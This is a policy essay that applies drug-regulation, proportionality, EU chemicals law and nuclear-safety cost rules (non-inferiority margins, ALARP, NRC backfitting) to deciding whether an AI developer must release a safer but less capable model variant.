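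No one knows how common such losses are. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, ran simulations using the margins of 174 real trials. Assuming that 69% of new treatments were worse than the old ones, they found that a treatment that passed a typical trial still had a 56% chance of being worse. When they assumed that only half were worse, the average chance fell to 36%. The result depends heavily on this assumption, and "worse" here includes losses too small for any patient to notice.

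Software makes the problem more pressing because a developer can replace it every few weeks. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated updates to a diagnostic program. They measured its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it catches, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Every update looked acceptable under a rule that allowed a 5-point loss, but after two of them both measures were 1.25 points lower. When the approval rule compared each update only with the latest approved version, quality kept declining.

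If every update is compared only with the original version, a program that has improved a lot can lose all its gains and still pass. Feng and colleagues instead required each update to be acceptable against every version approved before it. This stopped the decline but made approval harder. In another simulation, where updates were sometimes better and sometimes worse, comparing each one only with the latest version gave better average performance.

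Bio-creep is less obvious in AI because models usually improve from one generation to the next. Suppose the safer variant rises from 78% to 80% and then 82%, while the baseline rises from 80% to 85% and then 90%. Each safer variant is better than the one before it, but the loss relative to the baseline the developer could have released grows from 2 points to 8. A developer would notice this only by also testing each safer variant against the current baseline.

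### Terfenadine and its replacement

Regulators have also had to decide whether a dangerous product should stay on the market once a safer one existed. Terfenadine, which the FDA approved in 1985 and which was sold as Seldane, was the first allergy drug in the United States that did not make people sleepy. Doctors later found that it could cause a fatal heart rhythm in people who had liver disease or took it with certain common antibiotics and antifungal drugs. The body normally converts terfenadine quickly into fexofenadine, which relieves the allergy. The danger came from unconverted terfenadine building up in the blood.

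The FDA and the manufacturer, Hoechst Marion Roussel, sent warning letters to doctors in 1990, 1992 and 1996 and put a prominent warning on the label, but some patients still received the dangerous combinations. Meanwhile, the agency encouraged the company to develop fexofenadine as a separate drug, and approved it in July 1996 as Allegra. In January 1997 the FDA proposed to withdraw terfenadine, explaining its reasons in *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine* (1997). Until then it had considered terfenadine's risks acceptable. Those risks had not changed, but patients could now get essentially all of the drug's benefits from fexofenadine without the risk to the heart.

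The evidence was unusually strong for a decision made without a head-to-head trial. Fexofenadine did not disturb the heart's rhythm even at high doses, and five months of sales had produced no reports of serious rhythm problems. Everyone who had taken terfenadine had in effect already been taking fexofenadine, so new side effects were unlikely. The one clear loss was Seldane-D, a pill that combined terfenadine with a decongestant and had no direct replacement yet. The FDA judged that taking two separate pills instead was a minor inconvenience.

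The FDA did not apply this reasoning to every safer alternative. Two other non-drowsy allergy drugs had been on sale for years, but the agency had kept terfenadine available because some patients might respond better to it. That argument held until there was a replacement with the same active substance. *If terfenadine is banned why not astemizole too* questioned why the FDA had left astemizole alone, since a hospital pharmacist considered that drug, one of the two alternatives, about as risky as terfenadine. Astemizole's maker withdrew it in 1999.

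The terfenadine makers asked for hearings but then dropped their requests, and the FDA's final notice (1998) ended the drug's approval that November. The decision has held up well, and Americans have been able to buy fexofenadine without a prescription since 2011. A safer AI model is rarely as good a substitute for the old model as fexofenadine was for terfenadine. The situation is closer to that of astemizole, because the replacement is a different product that may serve some users worse for reasons nobody can predict.

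### OxyContin and the people who misused it

OxyContin is an opioid painkiller that releases its dose slowly. Some people crushed the original tablets and snorted or injected the drug to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced them with tablets that are hard to crush and that turn into a gel in water. Other companies wanted to sell generic copies of the original, which they could do only if Purdue had not withdrawn it for safety reasons.

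The FDA's *Determination* on OxyContin (April 2013) concluded that the original and new tablets relieved pain equally well but the original was easier to abuse, so the original's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. Laboratory tests had shown that the new tablets resisted crushing and dissolving, and experienced drug users liked snorting them less. The real-world evidence was weaker, and the agency wrote that field studies "suggest, but do not confirm" less snorting and injecting.

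Purdue Pharma had a lot to gain from the decision, which came on the day a patent on the drug was due to expire (Karst, 2013, *“Opioid Spring” Blossoms*). The company had petitioned the FDA in 2012, arguing that the original version was safe when taken as directed but that Purdue had withdrawn it for safety reasons. The company's interest is a reason to want independent evidence when a developer says that its own safer product should displace cheaper ones, though it doesn't make the decision wrong.

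The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula reported in 2018 that, after the change, heroin deaths rose faster in states where more people had misused OxyContin, which suggests that many users had switched to heroin. The tablets may have been harder to abuse, as the FDA expected, without making users safer.

A safeguard can also shift misuse of the same product from one method to another, as happened with another painkiller, Opana ER. Its maker introduced a crush-resistant version too, but the FDA's *Determination* on Opana ER (2013) found that the original had not been withdrawn for safety reasons, so generic copies could stay on the market. People who misused the new version switched from snorting to injecting, and shared needles contributed to an HIV outbreak in Indiana. In 2017 the FDA asked the company to take the new version off the market.

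Both cases are relevant to AI because the harm came from people trying to defeat the safeguard. A developer can show in the laboratory that a classifier stops known attacks, much as the FDA could show that the tablets resisted crushing. The developer still has to find out whether attackers give up, move to a rival's model or find a more harmful method.

### The whooping cough vaccine

Whooping cough, or pertussis, is a bacterial infection that can kill infants. The older vaccine contained whole killed bacteria and often caused fever, pain and long bouts of crying. A newer acellular vaccine, which contains only a few purified parts of the bacterium, causes far fewer of these reactions. The FDA licensed it for infants in 1996, and in 1997 a committee that advises the US government on vaccination recommended it for all five childhood doses.

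At the time, the acellular vaccines seemed to have milder side effects without any loss of protection. In an Italian trial published in 1996, two acellular vaccines each prevented 84% of cases, while the whole-cell vaccine prevented only 36%. But that whole-cell vaccine was unusually weak, and others had done much better elsewhere. The researchers had also followed the children for only about 17 months on average, which was too short to show how long the protection would last.

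The acellular vaccine's protection faded faster than expected. California had more than 9,000 cases of whooping cough in 2010, and ten infants died. Nicola Klein and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system there, found in 2012 that a child's odds of catching the disease rose by about 42% with each year after the fifth dose. In a later study, they found that teenagers who had received only the acellular vaccine in early childhood had more than five times the odds of catching it as those who had received the whole-cell vaccine. FDA scientists found that baboons given the acellular vaccine stayed healthy but could still carry the bacteria and infect others.

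The switch may still have been reasonable. Fear of the whole-cell vaccine had made vaccination rates collapse in Britain and Japan in the 1970s, and a vaccine doesn't protect children whose parents refuse it. The United States kept the acellular vaccine and added boosters for teenagers and pregnant women. The World Health Organization advised countries that still used whole-cell vaccine for infants to keep it. The same loss of protection matters more where whooping cough kills many infants and boosters are hard to deliver.

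An AI developer who tests a safer variant only at release could make the same mistake as the vaccine's early evaluators. A classifier that blocks 95% of attacks in its first month may block far fewer after a year of attempts to get past it, while still producing false positives. The developer would have to repeat the comparison periodically.

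## When the law asks whether a less dangerous alternative would do

A drug can pass a non-inferiority trial even if it is slightly less effective than the established one. Courts that review government measures often start from a stricter comparison, which rules out any alternative that is even slightly less effective than the measure under review.

Courts compare alternatives as part of the proportionality test, which they use to decide whether a public measure goes too far. The Court of Justice, the highest court of what is now the European Union (EU), gave a classic statement of the test in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), when it upheld a ban on giving growth hormones to livestock. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, so a government with several workable measures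 has to choose the least onerous. Its disadvantages must also not be disproportionate to the aim, a step lawyers call balancing.

Proportionality binds governments and does not by itself govern a company's choice between two models, but the same structure can be used to analyze that choice. The measure is releasing the more dangerous model, the aim is the work people want from the model, and the disadvantage is the danger.

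### Why strict necessity lets the dangerous model through

In a 1994 decision on cannabis, Germany's Constitutional Court said that a law limiting a fundamental right is necessary only if the legislature had no other means that was equally effective and less intrusive. Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, calls this the strict interpretation and finds similar wording in Canadian and Israeli judgments. Because the alternative must be equally effective, one that works almost as well does not count, however much less harm it does.

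Suppose a developer has three versions of a model and can put their risks on one scale, where a risk of 10 means ten times the expected harm of a risk of 1.

| Model | Tasks passed | Risk | Rules out A under strict necessity | Rules out A with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10 | – | – |
| B | 78% | 4 | No | Yes |
| C | 60% | 1 | No | No |

Let $u$ be the share of tasks a model passes and $r$ its risk. Under strict necessity, an alternative $N$ rules out a model $M$ only if

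$$u(N) \ge u(M) \quad \text{and} \quad r(N) < r(M)$$

B fails the first condition by 2 points, so A stays. A margin $\delta$, of the kind drug researchers use, relaxes that condition to

$$u(N) \ge u(M) - \delta$$

With a margin of 5 points, an alternative has to pass at least 75% of the tasks to rule out A. B does, so A is ruled out. C passes far too few tasks to rule out A or B, so the developer may release B.

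A might still fail the balancing step, but that step usually weighs a measure's own benefits against its own harm. If passing 80% of the tasks is worth a risk of 10, A satisfies this step too. A looks worse compared with B, because choosing A over B gains 2 points of performance but adds 6 units of risk.

Bilchitz argues that strict necessity can also be too strong. Harry Blackmun, a justice of the US Supreme Court, remarked in 1979 that only an unimaginative judge would fail to think of something slightly less restrictive than the law under review. Bilchitz gives the example of a German case about health warnings on cigarette packets. Making tobacco companies pay for an advertising campaign might inform the public at least as well and interfere less with their business, so a court applying the strict test might have to strike down a sensible law.

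Adding a margin makes this problem worse. A fourth model that passes 76% of the tasks with a risk of 9.9 would also rule out A, although the developer would give up 4 points of performance for almost no gain in safety. Justice Goldberg, an Israeli judge whom Bilchitz quotes, required the alternative to infringe the right "significantly less" than the law does. A workable rule for AI would need a similar requirement, so someone would have to set both the largest acceptable loss of capability and the smallest gain in safety that justifies any loss.

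Bilchitz prefers a moderate version of necessity, in which judges do some balancing while comparing the alternatives. But Dekhuijzen and De Hert (2025), in *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing*, call the debate over the structure of proportionality "far from settled" and ask whether the law demands the least intrusive means or only a less intrusive one.

### Trade law and the chosen level of protection

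World Trade Organization rules forbid many restrictions on trade, but a country may keep a restriction that is "necessary" for an aim such as protecting health or preventing fraud. The restriction fails if the country had a "reasonably available" alternative that complied with those rules and reached the level of protection the country has chosen. If the restriction exceeds that level, a slightly weaker alternative can be good enough.

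South Korea made shops sell imported beef separately from domestic beef, because butchers had been passing off imports as the more expensive local meat. In *Korea–Beef* (2000), the WTO's Appellate Body found that this system was not necessary. Korea had argued that an alternative must guarantee to eliminate fraud, and that investigations only uncover fraud after it has happened. The judges accepted that a country may choose its own level of enforcement, but doubted that Korea really wanted to eliminate all fraud, since this would probably have required a total ban on imports. They assumed it wanted to reduce fraud considerably, and concluded that investigations, fines, record-keeping and targeted checks could do that if Korea spent more on them.

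Korea's case was weakened because it relied on ordinary policing to stop similar fraud with pork and seafood, and in restaurants, which sold about 45% of the imported beef. Similarly, if an AI company's own security staff do nearly all their work with the filtered model, the company will find it harder to argue that its customers need the unfiltered one.

In *US–Gambling* (2005), Antigua challenged American laws against online gambling. The WTO's Appellate Body said that an alternative is not reasonably available if it is only theoretical, or if it brings prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties. It overturned a lower panel's finding that the United States should have negotiated with Antigua, because the results of negotiations are uncertain and so could not be compared with the ban. By the same reasoning, a developer deciding whether to release a model today can't count a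 safety method it hopes to have working next year as an available alternative. Waiting for the method is an alternative, though, and the developer can compare the drawbacks of the delay with the risk of releasing now.

The Appellate Body also required Antigua to name an alternative, and the United States would then have had to explain why it was not reasonably available. The United States did not have to list and refute every conceivable alternative. A similar rule for AI would require critics of a release to name a specific safer variant or way of limiting access, and the developer to answer them.

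The third case concerned Brazil's ban on importing retreaded tyres, which are used tyres with a new outer layer. Brazil wanted to limit the number of waste tyres, which can catch fire and collect water where mosquitoes breed. According to a summary by InforMEA, a portal for environmental treaties, the Appellate Body agreed that the ban was provisionally necessary and that none of the European alternatives was reasonably available. Brazil still lost because it applied the ban arbitrarily. It had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc, and its courts had let in used tyres by injunction. An AI company could have the same problem if it withheld a model from the public as too dangerous but gave it to its best-paying customers without checking how they meant to use it. The model might well be too dangerous for the public, but the company would not be basing its restriction on that danger.

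A fixed level of performance and a margin can lead to different decisions. Suppose a job requires a model to pass 75% of the tasks, and B passes 78%, which is within the 5-point margin of A. If the next version of A passes 90%, B is well outside the margin but still good enough for the job. A fixed level suits work where extra ability adds little, such as answering routine questions about a tax form. It is less suitable for defending computer networks, because the level a defender needs goes up when attackers get better tools.

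A fixed level of protection also gives a lot of power to whoever sets it. In *The meaning of ‘necessary’ in GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV* (2007), the legal scholar Donald Regan argued that the Appellate Body says it weighs costs and benefits but has never done so. In his view, its decisions rest on the principle that countries choose their own level of protection. But *Korea–Beef* shows that the judges do not always accept a country's account of its own level.

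### The lead pigments that worked better

REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, comes closer to testing whether the safer product is adequate. Companies need permission to sell or use the substances on its list of the most dangerous chemicals. If an applicant cannot show that the risk is adequately controlled, Article 60(4) allows permission only if the benefits of using the substance outweigh its risks and there is no suitable alternative. A very useful substance can therefore be refused permission because a suitable alternative exists, and the article does not require the alternative to be equally good.

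A dispute over two lead chromate pigments, a yellow and a red, raised the question of how much worse an alternative can be and still count as suitable. Manufacturers valued their bright, durable color and used them in paint for bridges, machinery and road markings, but the pigments can cause cancer and harm human reproduction. In 2013 the company DCC Maastricht applied to keep selling them for six uses. During the review, two EU countries and Norway reported that nobody there used the pigments for yellow road markings, and one of the EU countries had banned that use twenty years earlier. Most member states still supported the application, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, granted it in 2016.

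Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the authorization in March 2019 because the Commission had not properly established that there were no alternatives. Anne-Marie Vass, an official quoted in the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019), welcomed the verdict as good for companies already developing less dangerous products. This is a strong reason not to demand equal performance, because companies would have much less to gain from inventing a safer product if any loss of quality kept the dangerous one on the market.

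The Commission appealed. It acknowledged that substitutes were on sale for the intended uses, but said they did not perform as well. It had applied the strict version of necessity to paint by setting "a threshold of zero" for lost performance, so in its view no substitute was technically good enough.

In *Commission v Sweden* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the annulment, mainly because the Commission had granted the authorization while it was still unsure whether alternatives existed. The applicant has to show that there is no suitable alternative, and the Commission has to verify this before it grants authorization, although it may disregard negligible uncertainty. The court added that applying a general rule that alternatives must not reduce performance at all would itself have made the decision unlawful, because the regulation exists to get dangerous substances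 replaced and such a rule would often prevent this.

The Court rejected zero tolerance for loss as a general rule but set no other limit. The Commission had correctly pointed out that nobody can judge whether a substitute is technically feasible without first deciding how much loss to tolerate, so it still has to choose a limit for each use. That limit may still be very small for a use where a slight loss would make the product useless.

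The Commission had also tried to limit the authorization to cases where the pigments' performance was "necessary for the intended use", and told the companies buying the pigments to report on alternatives the following year. The Court found that this was not a real restriction, because it only repeated a condition the law already imposed. The limit also left the companies to answer a question the Commission should have settled first. Terms of service that allowed customers to use an unrestricted AI model "only where the safer model is insufficient" would have the same flaw, because customers, including any who meant to misuse the unrestricted model, would decide whether they needed it.

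The pigments stayed on the market after Sweden won. Because DCC Maastricht had applied in time, the law let it keep selling them until the Commission made a valid decision. Canceling the authorization would have removed its limits, including annual caps of 2,100 tonnes of the yellow pigment and 900 of the red. The Court therefore kept the terms of the unlawful authorization in force until the Commission decided again. A court that struck down a regulator's conditions on an AI model would also have to consider that the model might stay available without any conditions.

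After the 2019 judgment, the European Commission's *Assessment of alternatives* (2020) set out that a suitable alternative must be safer, feasible and obtainable in the EU. A product that works only in a laboratory does not qualify. If a suitable alternative exists but the applicant cannot yet use it, the Commission can still grant permission, provided that the benefits outweigh the risks and the applicant submits a substitution plan with a timetable. This option would be useful for AI, because a hospital whose software works only with an older, less safe model could keep using it while carrying out an agreed plan to switch.

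### When the regulator's demand is the measure

Proportionality also protects companies, because a government that orders a safeguard must justify the burden it imposes. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the risk at or below 5 and orders the developer to release only model C. Both B and C meet that target, but B is much more useful, so the order is more burdensome than necessary and the regulator should have allowed B. If the target were 2, only C would meet it, and any objection would have to be that the target itself was disproportionate.

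EU courts give regulators some discretion when a decision depends on complex technical assessments. EU law also includes the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act before they are certain about a danger. A developer can't defeat a regulator's demand just by showing that another safeguard might have worked equally well.

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the three steps to the tests that a regulator requires a developer to run. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks. Eleven of the researchers work at the European Commission's AI Office or its Joint Research Centre but wrote in a personal capacity, according to the Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026).

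In this scheme, a suitable test provides enough information about a specific risk. It should be realistic and rigorous, measure abilities relevant to that risk, and not be so easy or so hard that it fails to show a change in the model. The test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes computing power, staff time, and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. The regulator then weighs the information a test gives against its burden.

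Their example is the risk that a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three ways to test for it. HonestCyberEval is cheap, but it gives the model the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing the test is only weak evidence that a model could carry one out. BountyBench is closer to the way security experts work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most.

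Mougan and colleagues conclude that each method offers a level of information that the others cannot provide at a lower burden, so necessity does not eliminate any of them. All three are on the Pareto frontier, the set of options where improving one respect means worsening another. Models A, B and C are also on such a frontier, because each step up in performance brings more risk. Strict necessity can only remove options below the frontier, so it can't choose among these three models.

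Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could start with a cheap test like HonestCyberEval and require a more demanding one only if the model does well or other signs of risk appear. They compare the tests only qualitatively, without figures for what each one costs or how much information it provides, and they present measuring both as an open research problem.

They also soften the requirement of equal effectiveness. If the difference between two tests is negligible, a regulator could treat them as equally informative and require only the less burdensome one. This in effect allows a small margin, and someone still has to judge what is negligible. A regulator that used this rule to reduce a developer's testing costs would find it hard to explain why a safer model must be exactly as effective as the dangerous one.

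### Who defines the purpose

Anyone who wants to keep the dangerous option can define the purpose so narrowly that no alternative serves it. Korea did this when it said it wanted to eliminate fraud, and the Commission did something similar when it accepted no loss of performance in a pigment. An AI developer could do the same. Suppose A solves every task that B solves, plus another 2%, and those extra tasks involve the software flaws that are hardest to find. If the developer defines the purpose as finding those flaws, B's score falls from 78% to zero, which is outside any reasonable margin.

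The trade rulings offer a partial answer. In *US–Gambling*, the Appellate Body said that judges need not accept a government's own description of a measure's aim and can look at the measure's design and how it works in practice. A court or regulator could examine a model release in the same way. A company that advertises A to the general public as an assistant for writing and coding would struggle to claim that it released A to find a few rare flaws.

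Judges can also misdescribe a purpose. The Appellate Body replaced Korea's stated aim with a weaker one, largely by reasoning about what Korea could plausibly have wanted, and the weaker aim made the alternatives look adequate. Opponents of an AI release could go further and describe its purpose so broadly that almost anything would serve it. For example, they could say the aim is only to help people learn biology, which a textbook could do.

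A narrow purpose can also be genuine. A substitute pigment might work in road markings but fail in a plastic that must withstand heat, which is why companies apply under REACH for particular uses. General-purpose AI models have no single purpose, so a developer would also have to compare A and B use by use. If only specialists looking for the hardest flaws need A, that justifies giving them vetted access, as it did for the vaccine researcher, but not releasing A to the public.

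## How much cost engineering rules require for a gain in safety

A necessity test can show that a less dangerous model exists, but someone still has to decide how much to give up for it. Safety engineers have put this question in terms of money for decades, because the owner of almost any factory or reactor could make it a little safer by spending more. Their rules differ in how much the owner must spend for a given gain in safety.

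| Rule | The owner must adopt a safety measure | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even | if its benefit is at least as large as its cost | Standard cost-benefit analysis |
| Gross disproportion | unless its cost far exceeds its benefit | British workplace and nuclear safety |
| Technical feasibility | if it is technically possible | High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act |
| Minimum level | if the plant would otherwise fall below the minimum, whatever the cost | "Adequate protection" at US nuclear plants |

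American courts also use a break-even rule, the Hand formula, in some negligence cases. Meeting a minimum safety level can ruin the owner of a dangerous plant but costs nothing if the plant is already above it, so regulators usually add another rule for further improvements.

### The mine owner's computation

The British rule comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner named Edwards, who died when an unsupported part of an underground road collapsed. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach, according to CASCAIDr's case summary *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017).

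Lord Justice Asquith's explanation of "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* is still the standard one. The owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The law excuses the owner from making that sacrifice only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant next to the sacrifice.

Safety specialists call this rule ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The owner is expected to adopt the measure and has to justify refusing it. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), stresses that this differs from an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

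HSE inspectors seldom need a calculation, because they can usually compare a workplace with recognized good practice. A new technology may have little or no recognized good practice, and this would often be true of the most advanced AI models. The owner then has to follow whatever good practice exists, look for further measures, and adopt those too unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety. A few employers' unusually high standards don't bind everyone else until HSE recognizes them as good practice. If one AI developer used a very strict classifier, its rivals would not automatically have to copy it, but they would find it harder to argue that it was impracticable.

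The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which applies ALARP to British reactors, explains what counts as a sacrifice in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025). Lost profit counts, for example when a power station has to shut down while engineers install a safety system. A struggling company has to meet the same standard as a rich one, because the owner's ability to pay isn't considered. Owners may count only the extra cost, so if the station was going to shut down anyway, they can't include the whole shutdown. An AI developer could similarly count the profit it loses when customers leave, which is the lost revenue minus the computing costs of serving them.

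This accounting leaves out much of what other people lose when a model is made safer, because ONR lets owners count only their own costs. If a classifier blocked a vaccine researcher, the developer could count the lost subscription but not the delay to the vaccine. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) describes a similar gap for reactors, since ALARP does not explicitly include wider benefits to society, such as burning less gas. In its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to let ONR consider climate, national security and economic growth. An AI regulator would need a similar power to count the vaccine delay.

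### Tolerable risks

ALARP determines how much an owner must spend on reducing a risk, but the remaining risk might still be too high. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, HSE (1988) therefore published limits on a person's yearly risk of death.

| Region | Yearly risk of death | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Demands urgent reductions and may stop the activity |
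| Tolerable | Between the limits | Accepts the risk if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Does not normally press for more |

The regulator uses the regions to decide where to focus, but they do not replace the legal duty. A risk can remain unacceptable after the owner has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it, and an owner can break the law by refusing a cheap improvement even when the risk is already tiny.

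Limits on individual risk work poorly for an accident that could kill people all over the world. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing 8 million deaths. Averaged over 8 billion people, each person's annual risk of death is one in a million, which is about the level HSE's table classes as broadly acceptable. HSE has a separate benchmark for large accidents. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. The AI system's risk would be five times that limit, so a regulator that used only the individual limits would miss the most serious cases.

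The limits can also be too strict. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the government set up to modernize nuclear regulation, complains that ALARP sometimes works as a ratchet, demanding ever lower risks for negligible benefit. Its main example is ONR's target for the radiation dose that a nuclear site gives people outside it. The standard model of radiation damage assumes a 5% chance of death per sievert, the unit of dose, so a risk of one in a million corresponds to

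$$\frac{0.000001}{0.05} = 0.00002 \text{ sieverts} = 0.02 \text{ millisieverts}$$

A transatlantic flight gives a passenger about four times the target dose, and the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medicine. The target is not a legal limit, and an owner may stop short of it if going further would be grossly disproportionate. But the regulator lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen. Good performance by some plants therefore led to tougher expectations for all of them, which HSE's own guidance says should not happen under ALARP.

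The Taskforce wanted to replace gross disproportion with plain proportionality. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, supports the change and cites a 2011 UK Supreme Court judgment that called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the law. Nail is not neutral, because his law firm had proposed an almost identical change to the Taskforce.

In March 2026 the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, and aimed to finish by the end of the year. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late.

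### Adequate protection at American reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a separate rule, *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, for changes it orders after approving a plant or design. The NRC must require any change that is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, whatever it costs. If several methods would give adequate protection, the NRC normally lets the owner choose, but it may consider cost if it has to prescribe one itself. Once a plant provides adequate protection, the NRC can order a further change only if the gain in protection is substantial and justifies the cost. This test doesn't apply to changes needed to bring a plant into line with existing rules.

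Because this rule requires a substantial gain in safety, it is more lenient than ALARP for small improvements. Suppose a device costs 1,000 dollars and prevents 2,000 dollars of expected harm. Both a break-even rule and ALARP would require the device, but the NRC could not, because the gain is too small. This protects owners from having to make a stream of minor changes to plants the NRC has already approved. AI developers would probably want similar protection if a regulator kept revising its demands for models already in use.

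The strict separation between the two levels came from a lawsuit. The 1985 version of the rule let the NRC consider cost when deciding what protection was adequate, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down because the Atomic Energy Act did not allow this use of cost. The NRC revised the rule in 1988, and the same court upheld the new version in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* in 1989.

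Cost may still influence decisions indirectly, because the rule doesn't define adequate protection and lets the NRC change what counts as adequate. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare portable equipment for keeping reactors cool without normal power. It treated this as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits justified the cost, as it would have for an extra improvement. The NRC has to document its reasons for using an exception, so outsiders can challenge them.

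The NRC is now trying to reduce the pressure to go beyond the minimum. In July 2026 it proposed deleting "as low as reasonably achievable", the radiation-protection version of ALARP, from its rules while keeping the dose limits (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026). A second proposal would set new thresholds for design changes that the NRC initiates (*A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). A fixed limit is easier to plan for, but it gives a company no reason to adopt even a very cheap improvement once it has met the limit.

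### The rules applied to a safer model

Suppose a developer would earn £20 million a year less from a safer variant than from the baseline. The baseline has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident with £1 billion of damage, and the safer variant has a 0.5% chance. The yearly benefit of choosing the safer variant is

$$(0.01 - 0.005) \times \text{£1,000 million} = \text{£5 million}$$

The cost is therefore four times the benefit. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views held by an association of pipeline operators, gives a simple formula for gross disproportion. The owner may refuse a measure if

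$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{benefit}} > \text{disproportion factor}$$

No court has fixed the factor, and HSE has no formula for it. The usual figures come from John Locke, a former head of HSE, who gave evidence at the Sizewell B inquiry. He suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public, and around 10 for high risks to the public.

| Rule | Must the developer choose the safer variant? |
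|---|---|
| Break-even | No, because £20 million is more than £5 million |
| Disproportion factor of 3 | No, because £20 million is more than £15 million |
| Disproportion factor of 10 | Yes, because £20 million is less than £50 million |
| Technical feasibility | Yes, because the safer variant already exists |
| Minimum level: at most a 0.7% yearly chance of an accident | Yes, because the baseline does not meet it |
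| Minimum level: at most a 2% yearly chance of an accident | No, because both versions meet it |

If the minimum were 0.1%, the developer could release neither version. Under the American backfit rule, the answer would depend on whether the baseline already gave adequate protection. If it did, a £5 million gain would be unlikely to justify a £20 million cost.

In this example, the decision depends on the choice of factor. A factor of 10 seems to fit best, because the accident would mostly harm the public and a 1% yearly chance of a £1 billion disaster is high by the standards of industrial safety. But Locke's figures were rules of thumb for reactors, and nobody has shown that they suit AI.

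The result also depends on which alternatives the developer compares. ONR expects owners to start from the safest option and to consider partial measures if that one costs too much. Suppose the developer could narrow its classifier, so that the safer variant lost only £8 million a year and the chance of an accident was 0.6%. The benefit over the baseline would be £4 million, and the ratio 2. Moving from the narrow classifier to the original one would cost another £12 million for an added benefit of £1 million, a ratio of 12. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to adopt the narrow classifier but could refuse the rest. If it compared only the original classifier with the baseline, the ratio would be 4, and it would conclude that it had to adopt the original.

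### Article 9 and "as far as possible"

The EU's AI Act sets its rule on cost in Article 9, which covers high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. General-purpose models have separate rules. The European Commission's 2021 draft required developers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, but the European Parliament proposed "as far as technically feasible" instead. The final Act, adopted in 2024, uses the Parliament's phrase and requires the remaining risk to be acceptable.

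Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argued during the negotiations that the requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" was unworkable. A developer can always add one more safeguard, so a rule that ignores cost doesn't establish when to stop. Their evidence came from medical devices, where EU law used the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase much like ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), and the standard was then clarified to exclude economic considerations in Europe. The bodies that certify devices complained that manufacturers no longer knew where to stop. Some consultants told manufacturers to put their cost calculations in a separate document.

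In practice, certifiers came to accept "state of the art" safeguards as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared the same would happen with AI, because the state of the art may be little more than what leading companies already do. They pointed to Google, which had announced that it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted in order to keep up with OpenAI. If other developers copied Google, its commercial decision would become the legal standard without anyone asking whether it served the public.

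One proposal is a test of reasonableness, borrowed from negligence law, based on how likely and how severe the harm is, what the precaution costs, and how much it reduces the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometers per hour would prevent many deaths, but no country adopts one because it would make cars almost useless. Similarly, the safest technically feasible language model refuses every request, so a feasibility rule, like the EU's rule on lead pigments, needs a limit on lost usefulness.

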